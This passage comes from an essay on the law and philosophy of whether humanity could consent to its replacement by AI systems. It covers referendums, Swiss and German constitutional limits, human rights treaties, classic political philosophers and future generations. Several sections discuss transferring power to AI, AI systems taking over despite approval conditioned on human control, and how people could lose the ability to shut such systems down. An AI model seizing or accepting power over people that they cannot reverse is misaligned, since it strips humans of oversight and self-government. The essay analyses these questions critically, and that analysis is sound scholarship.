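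When the example is extended to all of humanity, genocide becomes harder to prove if the killers aimed at humans in general and not at any protected group. Prosecutors would then rely more on extermination, the charge that universal consent could most plausibly defeat. But if one woman withdrew her consent and the agency killed her anyway, the consent of eight billion others would not be a defense to a charge of murdering her.

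The organizers would have a better case if each person administered the lethal drug themselves. To convict the organizers of killing, a court must find that they caused the deaths, and in some legal systems a victim's free and informed choice breaks the chain of causation. In 2007 Britain's House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, because the man who died was an informed adult who had chosen to inject himself. If an international court followed that approach, supplying the drug to willing adults might not count as killing them. Prosecutors could still argue that a state-run supply system had inflicted conditions of life calculated to destroy a population.

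## What a democratic vote can authorize

No government could collect eight billion separate consents to humanity's replacement, so one that wanted a mandate would probably hold a vote. But a vote can settle a question even when people disagree, so its result would not show that everyone consented.

### The case for a mandate

The argument starts from principles that most states accept. Under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a government's authority rests on the will of the people. Article 1 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives all peoples the right to determine their political status freely. No political authority is higher than the people, and a decision about humanity's future seems to belong to humanity. If the world's voters are not allowed to make it, somebody with a weaker claim will, such as judges or the owners of a few companies.

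In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote that no fundamental law can bind the body of the people, not even the social contract itself. He also asked who has the right to stop a people that chooses to harm itself.

How much this argument proves depends on the kind of replacement. Voluntary childlessness needs no mandate, because anyone who favours it can already practise it. A vote matters only when it binds people who voted no. A vote for killing or compulsory sterilization would subject them to bodily injury. The argument works best for a transfer of power, since people can only decide together who governs them, and majorities do so at every election.

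The vote would also need the right electorate. If 90 percent of Swiss voters chose to let AI systems replace humanity, they could speak at most for Switzerland. A worldwide vote would avoid this problem, but under the International Law Commission's conclusion 7 it could not by itself change a peremptory norm. Anyone who argues that a vote can authorize replacement therefore has to show that it can do so while the present norms remain in force.

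### Swiss initiatives that may not go to a vote

International law treats a national referendum much like any other domestic decision. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state may not rely on its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty, and the same principle applies to customary international law. A state that killed part of its population after a referendum would be just as responsible as one that did so on a dictator's orders.

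Most countries deal with this conflict after the vote, but Switzerland tries to prevent it. Any 100,000 voters can propose an amendment to the federal constitution, and it passes if a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons, the Swiss regions, approve it. But the constitution of the Swiss Confederation (1999) requires parliament to declare a proposal invalid, in whole or in part, if it "infringes mandatory provisions of international law".

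Parliament applied this limit even before the present constitution stated it. In July 1992 a small nationalist party, the Swiss Democrats, submitted an initiative with 118,971 valid signatures. It would have expelled asylum seekers who had entered illegally, immediately and without appeal, and without first checking whether they faced persecution or torture at home. The drafters knew this conflicted with several treaties, so they included a clause requiring the government to withdraw from them.

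The Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft über die Volksinitiativen «für eine vernünftige Asylpolitik»* (1994), its advice to parliament, explained why withdrawing from treaties would not be enough. Switzerland could leave the Refugee Convention, the European Convention on Human Rights and the Convention against Torture on six or twelve months' notice, but not the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which deliberately has no withdrawal clause. It would also remain bound by peremptory law, which applies to a state whatever treaties it belongs to. The government accepted that the initiative could be carried out, since any state can break international law if it is prepared to take the consequences, but it asked parliament to declare the initiative invalid.

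Switzerland's parliament invalidated a popular initiative in 1996 because it violated peremptory norms. *The Legal Limits of Popular Initiatives in Switzerland* (Moeckli, 2017) lists only one other initiative that had breached this limit. In 2015, parliament invalidated just one provision of that initiative, which defined peremptory norms too narrowly.

An initiative to exterminate the population would clearly fail the test. The Swiss Federal Council's *Das Verhältnis von Völkerrecht und Landesrecht* (2010) gives the prohibition of genocide as its first example of a mandatory norm, followed by the prohibitions of torture and slavery. Moeckli's list is longer and includes the rights that the European Convention and the Covenant do not let states suspend in an emergency. The right to life is one of them, so the authorities could stop a killing programme without first deciding whether humanity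 is a protected group. Compulsory sterilization would probably fail too, as inhuman treatment.

A transfer of power is harder to fit into Moeckli's list of norms, which is not exhaustive but does not include self-determination. Swiss voters may propose almost anything that can be written as a constitutional rule, and they have twice voted on abolishing the army. An initiative to put an AI system in charge of the federal government without harming anyone might therefore have to go to a vote, though this is an inference. Parliament could answer that a permanent handover would extinguish political rights that international law protects.

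In Switzerland, an initiative can go to a vote even if it breaches a non-peremptory rule of international law. In 2009, 58 percent of voters approved a ban on building minarets, which UN and European bodies condemned as discriminatory. The Federal Assembly still checks whether initiatives are valid before they go to a vote. In December 2025 its *Bundesbeschluss zur Volksinitiative «Keine 10-Millionen-Schweiz! (Nachhaltigkeitsinitiative)»* (2025) declared valid an initiative to keep the population below ten million and sent it to the voters.

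In Switzerland, parliament decides whether an initiative is valid, and no court can review its decision. Moeckli objects that this leaves a purely legal question to politicians, who often argue about it on political grounds. If a majority in parliament favoured humanity's replacement, it could declare an initiative to authorize it valid, and nobody in Switzerland could appeal. Parliament's review would then have failed as a safeguard when people most needed it, although the killing would still be unlawful under international law.

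Switzerland is good evidence that a strongly democratic state can accept peremptory norms as a limit on its voters, but it does not prove that every state's constitution must contain such a limit. The Swiss Federal Council described the country's position as unique, because other states do not face the same questions about popular initiatives.

### Germany's unamendable clauses

Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, which lawyers call the eternity clause, forbids any amendment that affects, among other things, the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 makes human dignity inviolable, and Article 20 provides that all state authority comes from the people. The drafters, working in 1948 and 1949, remembered that in March 1933 the Reichstag had given Hitler's cabinet the power to legislate by passing an amendment with the required two-thirds majority.

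The eternity clause would block a law to kill the population, because such a law would violate human dignity. It would also block a permanent transfer of power to AI systems, because state authority would no longer come from the people if voters could never recover that power.

The Federal Constitutional Court applies the principle of dignity strictly. In 2006 it struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner that terrorists meant to use as a weapon. The court held that the state would be treating innocent passengers as mere objects in an operation to save others, even if the passengers had only minutes to live. Defenders of the law had suggested that anyone who boards a plane presumably consents to being shot down in such a case, but the judges called this an unrealistic fiction. They would probably be no more willing to presume that citizens consent to their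 own deaths by belonging to a state that holds referendums.

The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai gives a general explanation for such limits in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017). The people hold the original power to make a constitution, and they delegate the power to amend it to parliament. Parliament holds that power much as a trustee does, and may not use it to destroy the constitution. On this account, a limit can exist even where a constitution has no eternity clause. India's Supreme Court reached that result in 1973, when it held that parliament could not amend away the constitution's "basic structure".

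But if, as Roznai argues, the limits exist because parliament is only a delegate, they do not obviously apply to the people themselves. Roznai accepts that unamendable clauses cannot stop the people from making a new constitution, and he thinks courts should defer more to an amendment the more fully the people took part in it. The Basic Law provides, in Article 146, for its replacement by a constitution that the German people freely adopt.

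In its 2009 judgment on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, the German court held that only a direct decision of the German people, and not the country's institutions, could dissolve Germany into a European federal state. It did not decide whether the principles of the eternity clause would bind the people when they made that decision. A defender of replacement could therefore argue that voters may authorize it even if their representatives may not. An opponent would have to respond with international law, which binds the state under any constitution, or with a philosophical argument about what a people can do to itself.

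### No right to destroy the rights of others

The main human rights treaties let states suspend some rights during an emergency. This is called derogation, which here means one state's temporary measure, not an agreement to set a rule aside. Article 4 of the Covenant does not allow states to derogate from the right to life, even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Article 15 of the European Convention has a similar rule, with an exception for deaths from lawful acts of war. A right can be non-derogable in this sense without being peremptory. Still, if a government may not suspend the right to life even to save the nation, it is hard to see how a vote to end the nation could permit it.

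Article 5 of the Covenant deals more directly with the claim of a mandate. Under it, nothing in the treaty gives any state, group or person a right to do anything "aimed at the destruction of any of the rights and freedoms" the treaty recognizes. Article 17 of the European Convention is nearly identical. Both are known as abuse-of-rights clauses, and their drafters wanted to stop fascist movements from using democratic freedoms to abolish democracy.

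The Covenant's right of self-determination is in Article 1, so Article 5 applies to it as well. An electorate that cited the Covenant as authority to kill the minority would be claiming the kind of right that Article 5 excludes. The same holds for the right to political participation in Article 25. This is a short inference from the text.

The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar idea to Turkey's Welfare Party, which came first in the 1995 election and led a coalition government. Turkey's constitutional court dissolved the party in 1998, partly because some of its leaders had called for Islamic law and had not ruled out force. In *Refah Partisi v. Turkey* (2003), the European judges upheld the dissolution. They held that a party may campaign to change even a state's constitutional structure, provided it uses lawful and democratic means and the change is compatible with fundamental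 democratic principles. They thought the party's electoral strength made the danger more immediate. Critics thought the judges accepted the evidence against the party too readily, but the two conditions are now settled case law.

By that standard, a party that won an election on a promise to kill or disenfranchise everyone would fail the second condition, even if it had campaigned fairly. A party that only urged people not to have children would meet it, because it would not be trying to take away anyone's rights.

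Abuse-of-rights clauses stop people from relying on a treaty to justify destroying rights, but they do not create crimes or define consent. If everyone agreed to a course of action, it would be debatable whether anyone was destroying rights, but a vote almost never produces unanimous agreement.

### What a 95 percent majority leaves out

The United Nations estimates that about 8.3 billion people were alive in 2026, roughly 5.9 billion of them adults. If every adult voted and 95 percent chose replacement, the other 5 percent would be about 295 million people, roughly the population of Indonesia. No free national election produces a majority that large. The Swiss initiative against mass immigration, for example, passed in 2014 with 50.3 percent.

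With a more realistic turnout, many more people would not have agreed. If 70 percent of adults voted and 95 percent of them voted yes, about 200 million would have voted no and nearly 1.8 billion would not have voted, so nearly two billion adults would not have consented. Even a 99.9 percent yes vote on full turnout would leave almost six million opponents, and none of these figures includes children.

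These people would be spread unevenly. They might include most members of a particular religion, or nearly the whole population of a country that had voted no. Killing them would raise the question of genocide in its ordinary form, because the majority would be destroying identifiable peoples who had refused.

A defender of majority rule can reply that losing voters routinely have to accept the result. They pay taxes they opposed, and some governments conscript them to fight in wars they voted against. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that whoever joins a political society agrees to accept the majority's decisions. If so, the losers may have consented to whatever the vote produces.

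Consent to a procedure covers only what the procedure may decide. Members of a chess club who agree to accept majority votes about fees and opening hours have not agreed to let the club sell their houses. Locke likewise held that a legislature cannot have arbitrary power over people's lives, because it has only the powers that individuals could give it.

Conscription is the other side's best example because it lets a majority send unwilling people to their deaths, but it gives little support to a policy whose purpose is to end the community. The purpose of conscription is not to kill conscripts, and governments defend it as a way to preserve the community.

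John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that the people who exercise power are not always the same people as those over whom they exercise it, and that what we call self-government is in practice the government "of each by all the rest". Saying that humanity has chosen its replacement overlooks this distinction, because it treats the 5.6 billion people who said yes and the 295 million who said no as one person.

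The alternative to majority rule is to require everyone's agreement, which gives each person a veto. No government could levy a tax or build a road under such a rule. The veto makes more sense for killing and sterilization, where it is only the right each person already has to refuse a lethal injection or an operation. The 95 percent in favor would still be free to have no children. For a transfer of power, the veto would be unreasonable, since one person could block any change of government. Majority rule therefore has a serious claim there, and the remaining question is what a majority can do with the power of a whole people.

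### Whether a people can give itself away

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius thought that a people could surrender its freedom entirely. In *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625), he observed that Hebrew and Roman law allowed a man to sell himself into slavery, and asked why a people could not likewise hand over the right to govern it, "retaining no vestige of that right for itself". He thought a people might have good reasons to do this, for example if it faced destruction and could find no other protector. Someone who feared a catastrophe that only machines could prevent might use the same argument today.

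Grotius's permission has limits that make it less useful for justifying replacement. He was writing about who rules, and he denied that even a slave's master has, in full justice, a right to kill the slave. He also held that a state may not transfer part of its people to another ruler unless that part agrees, because he reasoned that the state's founders had not given the whole such complete power over its parts. On this view, the country that voted no in a world referendum could not be handed over with the rest.

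Locke rejected the premise of the comparison with slavery. He argued that a man does not have power over his own life and so cannot give that power to anyone else, because "nobody can give more power than he has himself". He applied the same reasoning to communities, writing that no society has "a power to deliver up their preservation" to another's absolute will. In his view, a legislature cannot even transfer its power to make laws, because the people chose that legislature and no other.

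Modern readers may have difficulty with Locke's claim that people may not destroy themselves because they belong to God, who made them. Anyone who accepts the right to a self-determined death that the German court recognized has rejected this premise. Locke's argument about legislatures does not need it, since that argument depends only on delegation, and it resembles Roznai's account. But the argument does not rule out the people themselves choosing machines as their new rulers.

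Rousseau rejected voluntary slavery without appealing to God. "To renounce liberty is to renounce being a man", he wrote, and an agreement that gives one side absolute authority and binds the other to unlimited obedience is empty, because a master who can demand everything owes nothing in return. He also argued that a people can delegate the task of governing but not its will. If it simply promises to obey, it dissolves itself by that act, because a people with a master is no longer sovereign.

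This seems to contradict his remark that nobody can stop a people from harming itself. The two are consistent if harming itself means making bad laws, such as a foolish tax, that it can later repeal. But a people that votes for a permanent master gives up the sovereignty it would need to reverse the vote, and Rousseau would say that nothing then remains to keep the agreement in force. His reply to Grotius is therefore about permanence, and he could accept machine administrators that the people remained free to dismiss.

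Mill reached a similar result from a concern for individual freedom. He defended the law's refusal to enforce a contract in which someone sells himself as a slave, even though people may normally decide what to do with their own lives. He argued that we respect a person's choices for the sake of his liberty, and that someone who sells himself gives up all future use of that liberty. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free".

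One objection to Mill is that many free choices close off later ones. A person who has a vasectomy, emigrates or requests euthanasia may never be able to undo it, and Mill's argument seems too broad if it condemns all of these. His own discussion suggests a narrower concern with arrangements in which a person goes on living under another's control and can no longer withdraw. He even doubted whether any contract, except one about money, should be completely binding. This concern applies closely to a permanent transfer of power, but less well to death, because the dead are under nobody's control.

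Newfoundland's history supports part of what Grotius said. In 1933 the self-governing dominion was close to bankruptcy, and its legislature voted to suspend self-government. From 1934 a British-appointed commission ruled the island without elections. So a democracy can hand power to unelected administrators, and few people thought that Newfoundlanders had ceased to be a people. But Britain had promised to restore self-government at their request once the island could support itself. In a 1948 referendum, 52.3 percent voted to join Canada, where Newfoundlanders would again elect their rulers. The result also bound those who had voted against joining, but they kept their lives and their right to vote.

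### What valid collective consent would need

Three conditions recur in the law on valid group consent: members must know what they are agreeing to, they must be free from pressure, and they should be able to reverse the decision. The clearest legal model is the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which requires a community's "free, prior and informed consent" before a government moves it from its land. It adds that the community should have "the option of return" where possible. The General Assembly adopted the Declaration in 2007, and it is not binding as such.

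Voters would need to know what the successors were like, whether they were conscious, and what would happen to people who changed their minds. Much of this might be impossible to check. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of legitimate government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. When citizens delegate power to a central bank, they can judge its record and replace its governors. With a superintelligent system, the relationship could be reversed, because the system would understand the voters far better than they understood it.

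Rost tests this on a milder arrangement than replacement, an AI system with limited powers over human affairs. He applies six requirements, including accountability and the ability of the governed to shut the system down, and finds that the system structurally fails four. Better institutions might fix two of these failures. The other two would need new political theory to explain how officials can justify decisions that no citizen can follow, and how people can contest a power that permanently outclasses them. Rost admits that his requirements come from democratic thought, which might seem to guarantee a negative answer, but he replies that they give varied results for existing institutions and that central banks largely meet the accountability requirement.

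*Freedom from pressure.* In its General Comment 25 of 1996, the UN Human Rights Committee said that voters must be free from "compulsion, inducement or manipulative interference of any kind". A campaign for replacement could easily fail this test. Both sides could use arguments written by AI systems more persuasive than any human, and the companies that owned those systems would have an interest in the result. Voters could also feel pressured to vote yes if they believed that a rival country was about to hand power to its own machines and feared coming second.

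*A way back.* Valid consent does not always require a reversible result. A patient's consent to euthanasia is valid although death is final, provided she can withdraw it until the last moment. By analogy, a society might guard against temporary enthusiasm by voting in 2040, 2050 and 2060, and going ahead with the replacement only if every vote passed. But the patient decides only for herself, whereas a voter who changed her mind after 2060 could be killed or ruled against her will because others had not changed theirs.

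In the transfer-of-power case, a replacement by definition cannot meet the condition that people be able to reverse it. If they can recover power by a later vote, they have delegated it and have not been replaced. Grotius and his critics disagree about whether this condition is necessary.

A defender of replacement could object that democracies constantly make irreversible decisions, such as going to war, damming valleys and letting species die out, and that banning them all would make government impossible. Refusing to create successors could also be irreversible if the opportunity passed. The first point is true, but a country that has flooded a valley still has voters who can punish the government and protect the next valley. A refusal usually leaves the question open, since people who vote no this year can vote yes in ten years, but they can't undo a yes once humans have been replaced.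 This is a good reason to require much stronger evidence of consent for a yes.

Some advocates of a handover propose a different safeguard. In a discussion of an essay published by the research organization Forethought, its author says that humans should hand over decisions only if they have guarantees that the AI systems reason well about morality. Like Faggella's test of a worthy successor, this condition concerns the quality of the new rulers. Meeting it could make a vote for a handover wiser but could not replace the vote.

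### Proposals that require public agreement

The closest precedent for a worldwide decision about the human species comes from debates about genetics. In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), the American health lawyers Annas, Andrews and Isasi proposed a treaty called the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. It would require member states to ban human cloning and any pregnancy that used deliberately altered, inheritable genes. The lawyers feared that such techniques would create a new species, and that the new species and ordinary humans would try to enslave or kill each other.

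According to Annas and colleagues, whether to alter the human species "should only be decided democratically", by a body that represents all the world's people. In the preamble to their draft, they deny that any individual, nation or corporation has the right to do it alone, so a referendum in one country would not be enough. In a footnote, they name the United Nations as the only current candidate for that body. This is a weak point because the UN represents governments, some of them unelected, and the draft contains no procedure for consulting the public.

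The proposal is most useful on the burden of proof. Annas and colleagues wanted to outlaw the techniques first, so that anyone who favoured them would have to persuade the world to change the law. Without a ban, scientists could go ahead until somebody stopped them, and the public's silence would in effect count as agreement. Annas and colleagues also report the biotechnology writer Gregory Stock's objection that each country would have an economic incentive to break the ban and capture the market. This objection applies at least as much to AI.

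Under this scheme, the public would decide whether anyone may change what humans are. A yes vote would permit certain births, but not killing, sterilizing or ruling the existing population. Annas and colleagues wanted the treaty partly to prevent genocide.

The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable. Both conditions must be met, so public support alone could not lift the ban. By 2026 more than 133,000 people had signed, according to Rost.

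The Statement does not define public buy-in or specify an electorate, a threshold, or whether an opinion poll would be enough. The Future of Life Institute published a poll of Americans alongside the Statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release, reports that 64 percent thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the present lack of regulation. The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 percent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The 5 percent figure does not establish this, since people who reject unregulated development may still want their country to build superintelligence first. Anthony Aguirre, another of the Institute's leaders, said that it had asked humanity whether this was acceptable, but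 the poll covered only Americans, who are about 4 percent of humanity.

It is also unclear exactly what the public would be approving. The press release defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reprints the Statement's introduction, where the phrase is "essentially all cognitive tasks". A system could meet the first definition years before the second, and a voter might approve of one but not the other.

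On either definition, the public would be approving only a technology that scientists believe humans can control. If the systems later took over, that approval would count against the takeover, because human control was one of the conditions of the approval.

Rost cites later writers, Aguirre and the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as arguing that it is impermissible to impose superintelligence on humanity without its explicit consent. Explicit consent is a stricter standard than buy-in because it can't be inferred from people using AI products or not protesting. But the decision is still about development, and requiring humanity's consent doesn't settle whether a majority could give it.

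Truthdig's opinion article *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* challenges the distinction between building superintelligence and being replaced by it. It calls the companies' work a tyranny because they are building the technology without the public's permission. It also argues that success would itself mean extinction, because superintelligent machines and a few people who had merged with them would displace everyone else. If that is right, anyone who knowingly votes to build superintelligence is voting for replacement, even if the ballot doesn't mention it.

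That conclusion depends on a prediction about the technology, and voters who did not share it would not have agreed to the result. The law separates accepting a risk from accepting a harm. A patient who agrees to an operation with a 20 percent risk of death has not agreed to let the surgeon kill her. Truthdig reports that Elon Musk puts the risk that AI kills everyone at 20 percent. A public that voted to go ahead on that estimate would have accepted a very large risk and imposed it on those who voted no, but it would not have permitted anyone to cause the deaths.

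## Children and people not yet born

Even if every adult on Earth agreed to humanity's replacement, the world's children would not have agreed. By United Nations estimates, about 2.4 billion people, nearly three in ten, were under eighteen in 2026. A two-year-old can neither agree nor refuse, whereas an adult who loses a referendum has at least refused.

Some adults cannot consent either, including people in comas, many people with advanced dementia, and people who live out of contact with the rest of the world. Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous peoples, counted 196 uncontacted groups in 2025. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, have driven visitors away with arrows, and India forbids outsiders to approach. An official who landed there to explain the proposal might infect the islanders with a fatal disease.

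Getting every living person to agree is therefore impossible in practice, though children could eventually cease to be an obstacle. If everyone stopped having children in 2030, the youngest person would be an adult by 2048, and the organizers could then ask nearly everyone for consent. But that population would already be dying out by choice, and a killing programme would only take away the decades its members had left.

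### What parents and guardians may decide

Because children lack capacity, the law lets other people decide for them. The Convention on the Rights of the Child, a 1989 treaty that every UN member except the United States has joined, makes a child's best interests "a primary consideration" in decisions about the child. Parents may choose a school, agree to an operation or move the family abroad. But they hold these powers for the child's benefit, and the treaty gives every child a right to life.

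The best-known statement of the limit on parents' authority is in *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944). A Jehovah's Witness had let her nine-year-old niece offer religious magazines on the street at night, and the US Supreme Court upheld her conviction under child labour laws. The Court said that parents "may be free to become martyrs themselves", but may not make martyrs of children too young to choose for themselves. Courts now routinely order blood transfusions for young children whose parents refuse them on religious grounds, although an adult with the same beliefs may refuse one and die. By the same reasoning, parents willing to die so that machines could replace humanity could not consent to their child's death.

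The law sometimes lets others end a child's life. Since 2024 Dutch doctors have been able to do so, with the parents' agreement, for terminally ill children under twelve whose suffering they cannot relieve. In 2000 the English Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, knowing the operation would kill the weaker one, because both would otherwise have died within months. The court overrode the parents' wishes and relied on necessity rather than consent. Both examples concern dying children, so neither is a precedent for killing healthy ones.

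Courts have disagreed about sterilizing people who cannot consent. In 1986 the Supreme Court of Canada refused a mother's request to sterilize her adult daughter, known as Eve, who had a mental disability. It held that a judge deciding for such a person may never authorize the operation for non-medical reasons. A year later Britain's House of Lords allowed the sterilization of a disabled girl of seventeen, finding it in her best interests. Neither approach would permit sterilizing healthy children for the benefit of their successors. The International Criminal Court's definition of enforced sterilization refers to the consent of the person concerned, so a parent's consent would probably not protect the surgeon.

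### Whether they would agree if they understood

Someone who favoured replacement might answer that children would agree if they could understand how good the successors would be. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". If a man would have sold his painting for $100 last week, when he did not know its value, that does not give anyone the right to take it for $100 today.

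Hypothetical consent is easier to defend in medicine. Surgeons operate on an unconscious accident victim without asking because she needs the operation now and almost anyone in her position would want it. A healthy child does not need to die, and the decision can wait until the child is old enough to be asked. The best evidence of what most people would want comes from adults who already understand the question, and few of them want to die so that a machine can replace them.

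Courts are cautious even when they know a good deal about the patient. Nancy Cruzan, an American woman, never regained awareness after a car crash in 1983, and her parents wanted doctors to stop feeding her through a tube. In 1990 the US Supreme Court held that Missouri could require clear and convincing evidence that she herself would have wanted the feeding to stop. Her parents could at least look for things she had said to friends. A baby has never expressed a view, so any account of what she would choose has to come from other people's ideas about what is good for her.

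An advocate could stipulate that the imagined child is perfectly informed and perfectly moral. The child would then agree to her replacement if it was right and refuse if it was wrong. But her agreement would be useless as an argument, because the advocate would first have to show that replacement was right.

### Declarations on future generations

People who have not been born cannot be asked at all. Three international documents deal with them directly, but none is a treaty.

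In 1997 UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a declaration on responsibilities towards future generations. The United Nations still refers to it in principles written for its own agencies. Under Article 3, present generations "should strive to ensure the maintenance and perpetuation of humankind", with due respect for human dignity, and nobody must undermine "the nature and form of human life". This is the closest any of the three comes to a duty to keep humanity in existence. The reference to dignity presumably rules out forcing anyone to have children. Under Article 2, the living should make every effort to leave later generations free to choose their own political systems, which is relevant to a transfer of power.

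The second document goes further but has less authority, because experts, not states, adopted it. Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues' *Maastricht Principles on The Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023) are presented partly as a statement of existing law and partly as a "progressive interpretation" of it. Under them, each generation is a trustee of the Earth. Violations include joining agreements that undermine the rights of future generations and developing AI systems that threaten those rights. People who want to do something risky would have to prove it safe, and guardians or holders of reserved seats in parliament would represent those not yet born. A treaty to replace humanity would be hard to reconcile with any of this, though voluntary childlessness would fit easily, since the principles expressly recognize no obligation to give birth.

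Heads of state and government adopted the third document, the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), at a summit in New York. It has the most political weight but the weakest content. Governments pledged to safeguard the "needs and interests" of future generations and to cooperate on demographic trends such as declining birth rates, but they accepted no duty to ensure that future generations exist. *Back to the Future?*, an analysis on the blog of the Italian Society of International Law, finds that the drafters carefully avoided the language of rights and obligations. Negotiators removed an earlier draft's mention of a right to health for future generations.

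None of these documents binds states, so a treaty to replace humanity would not be void merely for contradicting them. A declaration can still be evidence of what states accept as law. The UNESCO text is some evidence that governments want humanity to continue, but its wording, "should strive", is poor evidence that they accept an obligation. Binding treaties do not supply that evidence either. As SIDIBlog explains, they mostly mention future generations in aspirational terms or in preambles, which can affect how judges interpret a treaty.

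Courts have usually protected future people through claims brought by living people. When the European Court of Human Rights found in 2024 that Switzerland had done too little about climate change, it relied on the state's duties under the European Convention and did not recognize any rights of future generations. In other climate cases, children have sued on behalf of later generations. A lawyer trying to stop humanity's replacement would likewise do better to represent living children, who have an undisputed right to life.

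The documents' definitions also share a gap. The Maastricht experts define future generations as those that do not yet exist "but will exist", and the UN declaration similarly refers to those "who will inherit this planet". If humanity died out, no human generation would meet either description, so under these definitions the plan would violate no future generation's rights if it succeeded. An advocate of the plan could not plausibly claim that AI systems are the generations who will inherit the planet, because the rest of the UN declaration refers to families, public health and human rights.

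### An argument from the absence of consent

The moral case for future people does not depend on these documents. Its simplest version is that they have a stake in humanity's survival and cannot consent to its end, so the living may not decide for them. But this would forbid far too much. Nobody could build a dam or bury nuclear waste, because these decisions also affect people who cannot consent. Nobody could have a baby either, since no one agrees to be born. A better version borrows from the law of guardianship:

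1. People who would live in the future have a stake in whether humanity continues.
2. They cannot consent to its end.
3. Anyone who decides for people who cannot consent must act in their interests.
4. Ending humanity is not in the interests of future people.
5. Therefore the living may not end humanity, even if all of them agree.

English trust law is a good model for premise 3. Adult beneficiaries can together end a trust, but not if children or unborn descendants might also have a share. Since 1958 a court has been able to consent for the children and the unborn, provided the arrangement benefits them. If the living hold the Earth on trust for their descendants, they cannot divide it among themselves or give it to someone else just because they all want to.

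The philosopher David Benatar would reject premise 4, because he argues that coming into existence is always a harm. On his view, extinction would spare future people something bad. Most people, however, think their own lives are worth living and would expect the same of their descendants. Premise 1 is more difficult, because the people it describes may never exist.

### People who will never exist

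Decisions about the future affect both who will be born and how well they will live. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns gives an example in *Elizabeth Finneron-Burns*, Western University's profile of her work. People who drive and travel less to limit climate change will meet different partners and have children at different times, so their children will be different people from those who would otherwise have been born.

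Derek Parfit made this difficulty famous as the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If our descendants inherit a damaged planet, they seem unable to complain that we harmed them. They "will owe their lives to our negligence", as the New Statesman (2020) put it, because more careful ancestors would have had different children.

The non-identity problem applies most directly to a transfer of power. If AI systems took control in 2040, they would change where people worked, whom they met and when they had children. A woman born in 2150 would probably owe her existence to the takeover, so if her life was good, she could not say the takeover had left her worse off. But she could still object to being ruled without a vote. Similarly, slavery wrongs a person born into it even if she exists only because her enslaved parents met on a plantation.

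Extinction raises a simpler problem, because nobody would be left to complain. Parfit discussed the claim that an act can be wrong only if it wrongs someone who exists or will exist. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, report that he found it forceful but thought it described only part of morality. The claim directly threatens premise 1, because if humanity ends, the argument's "future people" are merely possible people, and it is hard to see how someone who never exists can have a stake in anything.

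Finneron-Burns accepts that conclusion. In passages that Beard and Kaczmarek quote, she argues that existence is a condition of having interests, not an interest itself. Someone who never comes into existence bears no burden, so the living owe them no justification.

Beard and Kaczmarek reply with the case of a child whose life would be nothing but suffering. Most people think that creating her would wrong her, even though she would not otherwise have existed. If a terrible life can count against creating someone, they see no reason why a good life could not count in favour. Following one of Parfit's late papers, they argue that existence can be good for a person without being better for her than never existing. On this view, the living would fail to benefit possible people but would not make anyone worse off.

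One worry is that if possible people have a claim to be brought into existence, almost everything we do is wrong. A couple who spend an evening at the cinema may prevent the birth of a child who would have been happy, yet nobody thinks they have wronged that child. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that such a claim can weigh less than the claims of people who already exist. This avoids the absurd conclusion but weakens the case against extinction by agreement, because the united wish of the living might outweigh the claims of possible people. Beard and Kaczmarek don't specify how much weight each claim has.

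Their reply may also support replacement. If merely possible humans have a claim to exist, merely possible conscious machines might have one too. Shiller's argument depends on machines having better lives than ours, and a planet could perhaps support more of them than of us. Opponents of replacement who rely on the claims of possible people would need to explain why only possible humans count.

### Finneron-Burns and contractualism

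Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would mean the loss of rational life and civilization.
- It would cause existing people pain or death.
- It would cause them psychological trauma.

She accepts only the last two. Her theory is contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this theory, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. The reasons for rejecting a principle must be some individual's own, so neither the value of civilization nor the number of happy lives is enough. Nobody could reject a principle on behalf of people who will never exist, though a person could reject one that allowed others to kill him.

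According to Finneron-Burns's article, a principle that permitted extinction would be acceptable if it had no *involuntary* bad effects on the interests of current people, so consent can make extinction permissible. A killing programme could never meet this condition while children were alive, since their deaths would be involuntary. The condition would be easier to meet if people instead stopped having children.

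Even then, today's children would have a complaint. If births stopped in 2030, a girl born in 2026 would be eighty in 2106 and no one on Earth would be younger than 75, but somebody would still have to grow food and nurse the sick. She would have had no say in the choices that left her in the last generation. Her complaint would be weaker if AI systems could look after her, but they could not so easily relieve the distress of watching humanity come to an end. Benatar himself thinks the last people might suffer so much that it could be right to have some children to phase humanity out gradually.

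### The value of humanity itself

A different approach does not require a victim. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. Unlike in extinction, other people will outlive them, and the question is why that matters.

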